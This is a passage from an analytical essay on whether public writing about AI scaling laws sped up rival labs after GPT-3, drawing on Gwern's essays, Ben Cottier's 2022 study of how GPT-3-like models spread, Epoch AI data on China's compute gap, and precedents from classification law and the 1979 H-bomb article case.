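Gwern did not find this argument persuasive before GPT-3. It felt "too much like a magic trick", because nobody could show that a real model would reach a low enough loss. Gwern knew the scaling papers but still suspected, from the performance of other large models, that the curves were starting to bend and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. A working model with 175 billion parameters settled the matter. If such an attentive and sympathetic reader doubted the published curves until then, a busy executive probably did too.

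Gwern's essay makes GPT-3's improvement look larger than it was. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. Using natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter.

Gwern thought that Google's two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the hardware, budgets and people to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, and could see OpenAI's results, but lacked "the courage of their convictions." In this account, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea. DeepMind expected general intelligence to require many separate algorithms, which its researchers would find one at a time, with the brain as a guide. It would pay to scale up a method that had already solved a hard problem, as it had with its game-playing programs, but it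 would not stake the company on a single simple network. OpenAI had less money and fewer staff. Since it could not beat DeepMind using DeepMind's approach, it lost little by betting on the scaling hypothesis.

To support this, Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, on why neural networks had taken so long to succeed. Sutskever said that the ideas already existed, and that once researchers had enough data and compute, they needed only the conviction that the combination would work. Gwern also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the atomic bomb. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener wrote that scientists who know a problem has an answer are about halfway to finding it. He thought the one secret about the bomb that governments might have kept was that building one was possible. Once that was known, scientists in other countries would need only a few years to build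 their own.

If the valuable secret is that a thing can be done, as Wiener said, then an essay that convinces a doubtful rival looks more dangerous than one that reprints a formula. But Wiener was writing about the atomic bomb, and nobody doubted that it worked after it had destroyed two cities. GPT-3 was a public demonstration too, yet many researchers were unimpressed. It proved that a very large model could write fluent text and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Rivals could accept this and still doubt that a model a hundred times larger would be worth its price or bring general intelligence any closer.

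Gwern's account of what the labs believed rests mostly on the models they announced, what their leaders told interviewers, and how researchers talked on Twitter. Gwern acknowledged this with phrases such as "as far as I can tell". A lab could have been training a large model without announcing it. In 2022 Gwern judged that DeepMind had turned to scaling fairly quickly after GPT-3, based on when it seemed to have started work on Gopher.

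Labs could also hesitate without doubting the results. A manager who saw no profitable use for a large model needed a product plan more than a theory of intelligence. On LessWrong in 2020, one commenter could not see what Google would do with GPT-3, which was probably far more expensive to run than Gmail's sentence-completion software, and wondered how many people at the company could approve a $15 million project. Gwern replied that better representations of web pages and advertisements would be worth billions to a search engine.

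### A few years' difference

If only OpenAI believed in scaling, the time other labs would take to catch up mattered a great deal. Commenters on LessWrong argued about this in August 2020, in a discussion of whether OpenAI's work was making AI more dangerous. One granted that rivals might not see scale as a route to general intelligence, but thought they would keep scaling anyway because everybody could see that bigger models worked better. Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have trained its 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG mainly to try out some software. Such companies would keep enlarging their models one paper at a time, because that was the obvious way to beat competitors. The commenter thought OpenAI's conviction let it jump ahead by "a handful of years" at best.

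Gwern disputed the word "obvious". For years, even decades, companies could have beaten their competitors by using larger neural networks, and had not. The necessary hardware had to fall in price to about $1,000 before anyone was fanatical enough to build AlexNet in 2012. Gwern added that a few years decides who gets there first. Many people's forecasts for general intelligence had shortened so much that a few years made up a large part of the time remaining. Nearly three months after the GPT-3 paper, no company had announced a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's.

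The other commenter accepted the point about ownership and said it was better for OpenAI to get there in 2024 than somebody else in 2026. But two years seemed too short to make much difference to AI safety research. Fanaticism also mattered less than it used to, since it is hard to be fanatical without results and the field now had plenty.

Both could be right, because they were answering different questions. A two-year delay may change which company leads but add little to what safety researchers know by the end of it. For a writer deciding whether to publish, that delay is also the most time an essay could gain.

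### What ChatGPT changed

*Just Pivot to AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, drew a strict moral conclusion from the rivals' disbelief. Judging by *All of sapphire's Comments + Replies*, its author was the forum user sapphire. The post starts from the claim that scaling had remained a secret in practice even though the proof was public. sapphire took this sense of "secret" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses the word for an important truth that few people accept. sapphire wrote that DeepMind had thought AI still needed fundamental advances, and that Meta's AI researchers became convinced only when they saw ChatGPT.

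sapphire thought it was "very unethical" to do anything that might convince more people of the scaling hypothesis while it was still a secret. sapphire knew the usual replies, that the idea was obvious or that OpenAI would convince everyone anyway, and answered that there had been some hope OpenAI would stop. ChatGPT ended that hope by setting off an arms race. Until then, sapphire had told people not to work on AI at all, partly because any impressive project might convince more people that scaling works. Now that the secret was out, projects outside the leading labs seemed worth doing again to sapphire, in the hope of steering AI in a better direction. One reader asked why such projects would be safer than work at OpenAI or Anthropic. Another thought sapphire was giving up too early on scenarios where AI is hard to make safe.

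The argument's logic holds, since nobody can persuade a developer who is already convinced. A writer in 2020 also had to consider that OpenAI might slow down, in which case other people's silence would have gained much more time. By the same reasoning, though, the objection still applied to anyone not yet convinced. sapphire expected governments to be among the next convinced, so in early 2023 there were still powerful people whom a writer could help to persuade.

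The dates fit this explanation less well. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, Gwern reviewed the previous two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. Several organisations had by then built their own versions of GPT-3, DeepMind and Google Brain were giving priority to scaling, and Facebook (by then part of Meta) was releasing a large model to the public. The period when an essay could have changed the biggest labs' decisions to build large models had therefore largely passed before ChatGPT existed. Gwern added that scaling was "still a minority paradigm" and that most researchers in the field had no interest in it, but these were mainly people who could not have trained such a model.

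Facebook's case also shows that a company can copy a large model without accepting the theory behind it. Its researchers built one while their best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, kept scoffing at scaling. Gwern's opponent had predicted something close to this in 2020, arguing that competition would lead companies to build bigger models whatever they believed about intelligence.

ChatGPT changed what companies did with their models. In a May 2022 piece, Gwern had predicted that the tech giants would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best systems directly. In notes added later, Gwern calls this "the most important wrong prediction" in the piece. ChatGPT was a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page, and according to Gwern nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be. Gwern compares it to Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet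 satellite that alarmed the United States into a space race. Google merged its two AI labs and set DeepMind to work on a rival to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT added very little evidence for the scaling laws beyond what the papers already contained, but it let executives, investors and journalists try the result for themselves. Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in 2020. The GPT-3 paper appeared in May without a blog post from OpenAI, and Gwern remembers the consensus as disappointment. Opinion began to turn that summer, when OpenAI gave some outsiders access to the model and they started posting what it wrote. By the end of the year the paper had won an award, and researchers were saying they had expected the result all along.

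This makes the rivals' disbelief awkward evidence for anyone who wants to blame outside commentary. Disbelief raises u, the chance that a developer is not already convinced, and may also raise m, the months gained. But developers who have ignored published curves and then GPT-3 itself are unlikely to be moved by an essay about them, and this lowers a, the chance that they act because of it. Suppose that r, the chance of reaching the developer, is 0.3 as before, that u is 0.9 and that the essay could save two years. If one unconvinced developer in ten would act on it, the expected speed-up is

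0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 24 months = 0.65 months, or about 20 days.

If only one in a thousand would, it is less than five hours. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but the history is some evidence for a low value of a, at least for executives who had waited for a product. The case for a higher value is that an essay can supply an argument the papers left out, as Gwern's did about the worth of small reductions in loss.

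In a 2020 essay, Gwern predicted that the scaling hypothesis was so unpopular that few organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'." Gwern therefore had little reason to fear starting one. Gwern also asked in the essay whether GPT-3 would lead to a race in which people casually discussed models a hundred times larger, trained on video and robotics data as well as text and able to plan across thousands of tasks. The answer given in a note dated October 2025 is "Roughly, yes."

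The forecast held for the first few months, was already doubtful by May 2022, and had clearly failed after ChatGPT. Gwern was right that the big labs were sceptical in 2020, but thought they were too set in their ways to change in time. They changed within about two years, so any head start an essay could have given them was probably shorter than Gwern's view of them implied.

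## How quickly other developers followed GPT-3, and what sped them up

In 2022 Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours studying how models like GPT-3 had spread from OpenAI to other developers, and what had sped up or slowed that spread. Rethink Priorities, where he held a fellowship, published the results that December, with a summary in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Cottier used *diffusion* to mean the spread of models, code, data and insights from one developer to another.

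He wrote detailed case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, and surveyed every similar model he could find up to 1 September 2022. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all of its parameters for every token, and was trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. Thirteen models met this definition. Seven of the nine models in the case studies met it, and he included the other two because their weaker results were informative. He also interviewed or wrote to about 30 people. About 17 had worked on large language models, and the rest studied AI governance.

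For most quantities, Cottier gave a best guess and a range that he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. The upper end of many of these ranges is ten times the lower end. He warned that much of his data was highly uncertain and that many of his conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

### How long the followers took

The GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020. The table gives Cottier's estimates of when the main followers finished their models, often months before announcing them.

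| Model | Developer | Ready by about | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and Chinese partners | October 2020 | Worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | Possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | June 2021 | Similar |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | July 2021 | Probably as good |
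| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | September 2021 | Probably as good |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | Similar |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and French state agencies | July 2022 | Similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu, China | August 2022 | Better |

DeepMind had a better model seven months after GPT-3, but outsiders did not know about it until DeepMind published the Gopher paper a year later, in December 2021. The first GPT-3-like model that the public heard about was Naver's, twelve months after GPT-3, and several more followed within the year.

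Most of these developers made a larger network, or one for another language, rather than trying to copy GPT-3, because a model that is new in some way attracts more attention than a copy. Meta's team was the first to attempt an exact replication and succeed. It published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, and gave researchers access to its parameters on request. The model scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which narrowly met Cottier's standard for a replication.

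GPT-3 was easier to copy than the 23-month lag suggests. Cottier estimates that Meta's project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta published about four months after the training ended. So about sixteen of the 23 months passed before the project began. Falling prices and better software made the work easier in the meantime, but for much of the lag Meta had not decided to do it.

### How early GPT-3 was, and how much it hurried others

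Cottier wanted to know how far GPT-3 had brought the field forward. He began by asking when an informed observer in early 2020 would have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute, and answered in three ways:

- He extended the trend in training compute from Epoch's dataset, using only models older than GPT-3. Depending on which models he included, the trend reached GPT-3's compute 9, 17, 22, 33 or 75 months after GPT-3 actually appeared. His weighted average was 25 months.
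- The trend describes typical models, and the largest models of their time often use about ten times more compute. He therefore also asked when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The answer was two months after GPT-3.
- A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab told him that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs towards scaling about a year early. He counted this as twelve months.

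He gave the three answers weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

This is the source of his estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He thought the interval should probably be wider, because the first two methods use the same data. Two of the three methods gave answers outside the interval. He said the second method came closest to what he was trying to measure, and that method alone suggests GPT-3 was hardly early.

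He then used the 11 months as a starting point to estimate how many months GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google. He lowered the figure for two reasons. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models as an engineer at Google, told him that GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising. Interest in such models had also been growing since 2018, when OpenAI released the first GPT and Google released BERT, and the compute trend did not fully capture this. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what either company had been planning. His final estimate was six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

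Cottier's third estimate was that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, it would have taken six months (again 1 to 18) for anyone else to discover the scaling laws or build a model with GPT-3's abilities. He took this number directly from his estimate for DeepMind and Google, so the two do not confirm each other.

Some evidence suggests that other labs might have developed a model like GPT-3 independently. DeepMind was already working on Gopher's predecessors before GPT-3 became public, and some people at OpenAI feared that a rival would publish first. However, nobody announced a comparable model for a year, which is more than enough time to build one. Cottier thought it less than 50% likely that another lab had been about to publish when GPT-3 came out and held its paper back to add something new. The extra work would probably have taken under six months, and no such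 paper appeared in that time.

Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, gave the most direct testimony. He moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and he told Cottier that DeepMind started scaling up language models soon afterwards to use them in research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push," he said. If DeepMind had already begun, OpenAI's paper could not have given it the idea, though it could have enlarged the project or sped it up. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020. If the six-month estimate is right for DeepMind, then without GPT-3 it would have finished a similar model around the middle of 2021.

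### What held developers back

Cottier found that the main obstacle for most developers was getting enough compute, followed by getting the necessary expertise. He also estimated how much OpenAI spent on GPT-3 and how much Meta spent to replicate it two years later.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
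| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips accounted for most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. Even so, he estimated that the total compute for an average project of this kind cost 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. He was 85% confident that only companies with more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one, had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model. Universities, volunteers and government labs had not built one alone.

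EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 and got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters. Sid Black, who did most of the work on it, estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the group had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this was too optimistic, because a team that has never trained a model as large as GPT-3 does not know what will go wrong.

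The skill in question is mostly engineering. Someone has to spread one training run across many chips and work out why it failed, and academic researchers are seldom trained or rewarded for that work. Skill and money can partly substitute for each other. In Cottier's rough model, one of the best labs could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with a total compute budget of about $2 million. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could afford to waste more compute.

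DeepMind and Google faced a different obstacle. Both already had the chips, engineers and data. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the gains from scaling would be so predictable. Gwern, writing outside the labs, had reached much the same view in 2020. Essays can convince a developer of this but can't provide the chips, so a persuasive writer had the best chance of helping the developers with the most money.

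### What sped them up

Cottier ranked three things that made it easier or more likely for a developer to build such a model. The most important was publicity about GPT-3's abilities, followed by compute that somebody else paid for, and then free software for training large models.

The sponsors had various motives. CoreWeave, a start-up preparing to rent out chips, lent them to EleutherAI for free so that the group would test them. French state agencies gave about €3 million worth of supercomputer time to train BLOOM, a model that anyone could download. Such help mostly let smaller groups get to where the leaders had been in 2020.

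The software helped companies too. In 2019 Nvidia released Megatron-LM, the code behind its 8-billion-parameter model, and later added methods for spreading a model over thousands of chips. Meta, AI21, and the teams behind BLOOM and EleutherAI's model all used it. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 told the researcher Toby Shevlane that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could do the same.

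Cottier used the term *diffusion cascade* for this process, in which other developers release tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods that together fill in whatever the original lab left out. OpenAI never released the software it had used to train GPT-3, and Nvidia's engineers spent time developing a substitute. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore delays followers less than it seems to, because they can piece together the rest.

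He estimates that most kinds of disclosure helped followers only a little. EleutherAI copied the training settings in the GPT-3 paper, which saved it about a month. The lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta, which had more engineers, by two weeks. Publishing all the settings saves a follower about 8% of the compute needed for a replication. GPT-3's existence may have saved DeepMind and Google six months, a large effect by comparison, although it gave them very little that they could not have worked out themselves.

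### Seven quiet weeks

OpenAI staff told Shevlane that they had delayed the GPT-3 paper, partly because they worried about speeding up progress towards general intelligence, and had written it to avoid hype. One of them said of the delay, "it's months, it doesn't really count." Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and could have published four months earlier than it did. DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier.

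The GPT-3 paper came out on 28 May 2020. Until 11 July, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak. They then jumped to 36%, and peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July. Shevlane found the same pattern in about 63,000 tweets about GPT-3 from 12 to 22 July, with almost none at the start and about 900 every three hours around 20 July. Interest rose once people with early access to OpenAI's API (a service through which outside programmers can use a model) began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do. The tweets that spread furthest showed it writing working software.

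Nobody learned anything about scaling laws from those posts, but they made GPT-3's abilities obvious to people who would never have read a long technical paper. The first well-known outside essay on what GPT-3 meant for other companies' budgets was Andy Jones's warning about an overhang. Slashdot shared it on 28 July, a few days after the searches had peaked, so it reached readers who had already seen the demonstrations.

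### Attention and publication

Cottier concluded from cases like these that a finding's spread depends as much on other developers' attention as on publication. His main example is DeepMind and Google, which could both read the same papers and had the means to act on them. DeepMind, which was already interested in large language models, passed GPT-3 in seven months, while Google, which had paid less attention, took an estimated 18. Turc told him that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether this would have been a priority.

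The comparison is suggestive but has some weaknesses. Google had trained a 137-billion-parameter model before September 2021, so it was not ignoring scale, and its PaLM model had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. The argument is also a little circular, because each lab's speed is part of the evidence for how much attention it was paying. Cottier acknowledged that DeepMind might have understood the benefits of scale as well as OpenAI did but been less willing to bet on them. If so, more attention would not necessarily have made DeepMind faster.

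He concluded that developers should think as carefully about how they draw attention to a finding as about whether to publish it. Epoch's staff had acted on a similar idea when they dropped topics they did not want to point people towards. On this view, promoting a scaling law may be unsafe even if it is already public.

But Cottier did not study promotion by outsiders. In his account, GPT-3 as a whole sped up DeepMind and Google, and he could not tell whether the effect came from what insiders had heard before publication, from the paper, or from the excitement in July. Irving's remark about an organizational push does not distinguish them either. All three came from OpenAI or from people using its product. An essay explaining why the curves will continue is different, and the study does not estimate its effect.

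The study does help bound that effect. Suppose that GPT-3 and everything people wrote about it sped up DeepMind and Google by six months. If commentary on scaling accounted for a twentieth of this, all such commentary together sped them up by about nine days. The twentieth is invented, and the six months could be one month or eighteen. Six months is also not a strict upper limit, because an essay might persuade a company of something that GPT-3 alone had not, such as the value of a model a hundred times larger. In the earlier formula, Cottier's work suggests a plausible value for m, the months gained once a developer is convinced, but it provides almost no evidence about a, the chance that an outsider's essay does the convincing.

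The sample is also one-sided, because Cottier studied developers who built or tried to build a large model. He pointed out that outsiders can't see companies' decisions not to pay for one. Nobody knows how many managers saw the demonstrations in July 2020 and did nothing.

### China and South Korea in 2021

It is harder to argue that an outsider could have made a difference to the four Asian models that followed GPT-3 most closely, because their developers were further from the discussion in California and London.

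PanGu-alpha was the earliest and weakest. Huawei and its partners built it with 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3 had, but trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Training used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. Cottier could not tell whether the team ran out of time or money, or hit a technical problem it could not solve.

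The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much this raised PanGu-alpha's loss, though it is based on DeepMind's training text and may fit Chinese less well. It predicts a loss of 2.15 for PanGu-alpha and 2.01 for GPT-3. With the same compute as PanGu-alpha, a model of 20 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens would have reached about 2.06, if the team could have found that much text. The developers had matched GPT-3's widely quoted parameter count but used less training text, and the amount of text did more for GPT-3's performance.

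Naver did better. It installed new supercomputers in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, and announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021. One database puts the model's training compute at a sixth of GPT-3's, but the parameter and token counts in Naver's announcement imply more than twice GPT-3's. Cottier preferred the higher range but was only 50% confident that HyperCLOVA was as good as GPT-3. Inspur's Yuan 1.0, with 245 billion parameters, used slightly more compute than GPT-3.

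The last of the four, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, came from Baidu, which had published its own scaling curves in 2017. Baidu finished the model nearly four years after that paper and about 16 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Chips had become better and cheaper by then, and Baidu had help from Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-sponsored institute that also took part in PanGu-alpha. Still, the order of events suggests that a rival's working model influenced Baidu more than its own scaling curves had.

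Interest in the region was high. In 2020, GPT-3 made up a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country. South Korea's share was second, at about a third of China's, and the United States came 17th. China's figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because China blocks Google and the people who get around the block are unusual. Still, the figures are consistent with news of GPT-3 spreading quickly to places where developers soon began to copy it. Cottier did not estimate how many months GPT-3 saved these four companies, and none of his evidence connects their decisions with English-language essays about scaling.

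### How far behind the followers are now

Since then the leaders have grown much more secretive and their models far more expensive, but the lag has stayed at a matter of months. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have reached the same scores seven months later on average. Several Chinese companies' strongest models are now open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its successive estimates of how far such models trail closed ones.

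| Models that trail | Measure | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | General index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | 2023 to December 2025 |
| Open-weight | General index | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| Open-weight | General index | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

In cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, the lag is longer than on the general index. A separate analysis by a British government institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), put it at four to seven months. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber measure is GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, which paid for the training of GLM-130B in 2022, when it was called Zhipu.

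These numbers are not directly comparable with Cottier's. He measured how long others took to match one unusually early model after OpenAI published it, while Epoch measures how long ago the best models were as capable as the followers' models are today. But both suggest that followers are months behind, with no sign that the gap has grown to years.

The gap in hardware is much wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (November 2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

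Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which implies well over a million for Colossus 2. Horinger's chips are also less efficient than Colossus 2's. The site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 946 for Colossus 2, so Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity with 18% of its power.

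Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese site than Horinger. This site, in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, only about a tenth as many as Colossus 2.

China has plenty of electricity but struggles to make enough good chips. American export controls keep Nvidia's best products out of the country and limit the equipment and memory Huawei can get for its own. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The shortage of fast memory should ease by 2028, but Epoch AI expects the weaker performance of each chip to be the tighter limit by then. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China will make that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t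 about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

### Whether knowledge or chips hold followers back

Chinese companies rent computing abroad as well as using their own chips, which helps explain why they lag by only seven months. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the *South China Morning Post*, Chinese users will have remote access this year to foreign capacity equivalent to about a million H100s. That is twelve times as much as Horinger has and nearly as much as Colossus 2. Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI*, identifies two other sources of help, which are Nvidia chips smuggled into China and the outputs of American models,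 which Chinese companies use to train their own. Washington and the American labs moved to close off all three in November, and it is too early to see the effect on the lag.

Chips are therefore the main thing holding Chinese developers back, and belief in scaling is now common among them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, reportedly plans a data centre of about a gigawatt in Inner Mongolia (The Next Web, *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). Companies with such plans already believe that bigger models work better, so telling them about scaling in general terms does practically no harm.

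Knowing how to get the same result with less compute may also have become more valuable to developers with few chips, who gain more from such methods than labs with many. Cottier calculated in 2022 that DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds, and that this would lead perhaps 20 more developers to build such models by August 2024. He used DeepMind's published formula, and with the corrected constants the saving is about two-fifths. For a developer that cannot buy more hardware, that is still equivalent to having two-thirds more chips.

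## What outside writers add to findings that are already public

DeepMind published the Chinchilla result itself, so the outsiders who wrote about it afterwards revealed no secret. The case against them rests on other effects of writing. A writer can combine published facts to reach a conclusion that isn't in any one of them (synthesis), explain a difficult paper, or bring it to people who never read papers. A writer with a good reputation can also make an idea respectable enough for a cautious manager, investor or official to act on it (legitimation). Examples of each are easy to find, but there is little evidence that any of them changed a developer's plans.

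### Harmless facts put together

Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set the rules for classified information in the United States, lets officials classify a collection of facts even if each fact is unclassified. Under Section 1.7(e), the collection must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that is itself sensitive enough to classify and that the separate facts don't already reveal. An earlier order had the same wording. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Navy classifiers were told to keep the rule in mind because the Navy stores and sends so much data.

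The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so no official could use it against an essay on AI, but its conditions are still a useful test of one. Andy Jones's 2020 post on the overhang clearly meets the novelty condition. Neither OpenAI's paper nor Google's accounts alone showed that Google could afford a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3. That became plain only when Jones put the numbers side by side. It is less clear that this was sensitive. The order requires an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the people who worried about Jones's post could describe only a general fear that other companies would hurry.

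People who classify information for a living disagree about the rule. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1992) compares a secret to a jigsaw puzzle. He argues that if the whole picture is secret, at least one piece must be secret too, because an adversary can put the pieces together as easily as anyone else. And if releasing one fact does no damage, releasing a thousand such facts does none either. When a collection of harmless facts seems to reveal a secret, Quist concludes that officials have probably misjudged one of the facts. He also thinks the rule is hard to apply. He cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, and nobody can say whether a list of 23 or 499 should be classified.

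Quist treats a collection differently if it took an expert to make. An expert who picks out the reliable facts, or comments on them, adds new information, and officials should judge that information like any other. The best-known writing on scaling adds information in this way. Even Epoch's dataset of training compute needed expert judgement, because developers often do not say how much compute they used and somebody has to estimate it from other details.

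Quist also tells officials to assume that anyone who receives a fact is highly qualified in the field and knows everything already released about it. Defenders of open discussion of scaling assumed much the same about AI companies. In 1979 an American judge had to decide how safe that assumption was.

### The H-bomb article

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information in public sources. The government replied that it could censor even public information if drawing it together created an immediate, direct and irreparable danger. That March, Judge Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). He believed that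 no American court had issued such an order before.

Warren gave considerable weight to Morland's skill. Even if some of the information was public, Morland needed the expertise to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. Warren mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren also described a mistake from the late 1930s, when physicists in several countries were working on the idea of a chain reaction. A French team's equation left out the fact that neutrons released by one fission can cause others, which is what makes a chain reaction possible, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Experts can therefore miss something in a published result that looks elementary once somebody points it out.

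Warren doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because building one took a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. He thought the article might still help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and finish sooner. People who fear that essays on scaling help slower competitors have a similar reader in mind, one who already has the industry and could use the information to save time.

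Warren also found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, so the case does not show that public facts alone become dangerous in combination. By June the magazine had a stronger argument. Two government reports had mistakenly been on the open shelves of a Los Alamos library for several years, and one contained all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. Newspapers and magazines had also begun to print partial accounts. In his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren rejected the claim that "the secret is out". He wrote that nobody could tell whether foreign scientists had seen the library's copies, and that the press accounts were vague and speculative. He quoted an earlier court on the difference between a reporter guessing that something is true and an official in a position to know.

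The secret came out anyway. Parker (2009) recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, set out the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that as well. The government gave up, an appeals court lifted the order, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. The source of the H-bomb writers' knowledge remained in dispute. Babcock and O'Toole (1979) report in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* that officials suspected sympathetic scientists at government laboratories of helping them. If those scientists did help, the case is weaker evidence of what an outsider can do with public material.

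The comparison with scaling fails in several ways. OpenAI and DeepMind published their curves deliberately and under their own names, so there was no equivalent of the missing concept that Warren worried about. Morland's readers already knew that hydrogen bombs worked and would have wanted to know how to build one. AI companies in 2020 had most of the know-how but doubted that a giant model was worth the money, so an outsider could add an argument for spending it. A hint would also have saved less time in AI. Twenty-six years after the first hydrogen bomb, only five countries had built one, and a good hint might have saved another country years. About ten developers finished models roughly as good as GPT-3 within 27 months of the GPT-3 paper, so a hint to one of them could have saved months at most.

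The best example of synthesis about scaling is Gwern's 2020 essay. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in August 2024, Gwern gives two reasons why so many people who wrote about AI missed scaling. They had not noticed important results scattered across the literature, such as Baidu's 2017 paper, which had no immediate use and "sort of got forgotten". They also believed that clever algorithms mattered more than compute. Gwern partly blames research papers for this belief, because researchers write a tidy account of where an idea came from and leave out the trial and error that needed all the compute. Someone who reads hundreds of papers can correct both mistakes using only public information.

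There is much less evidence that the essay changed what any lab did. Patel, a well-connected interviewer, introduces Gwern as someone who has "deeply influenced the people building AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but neither of them names a person who changed plans or a project that began sooner because of it.

### Explaining Chinchilla

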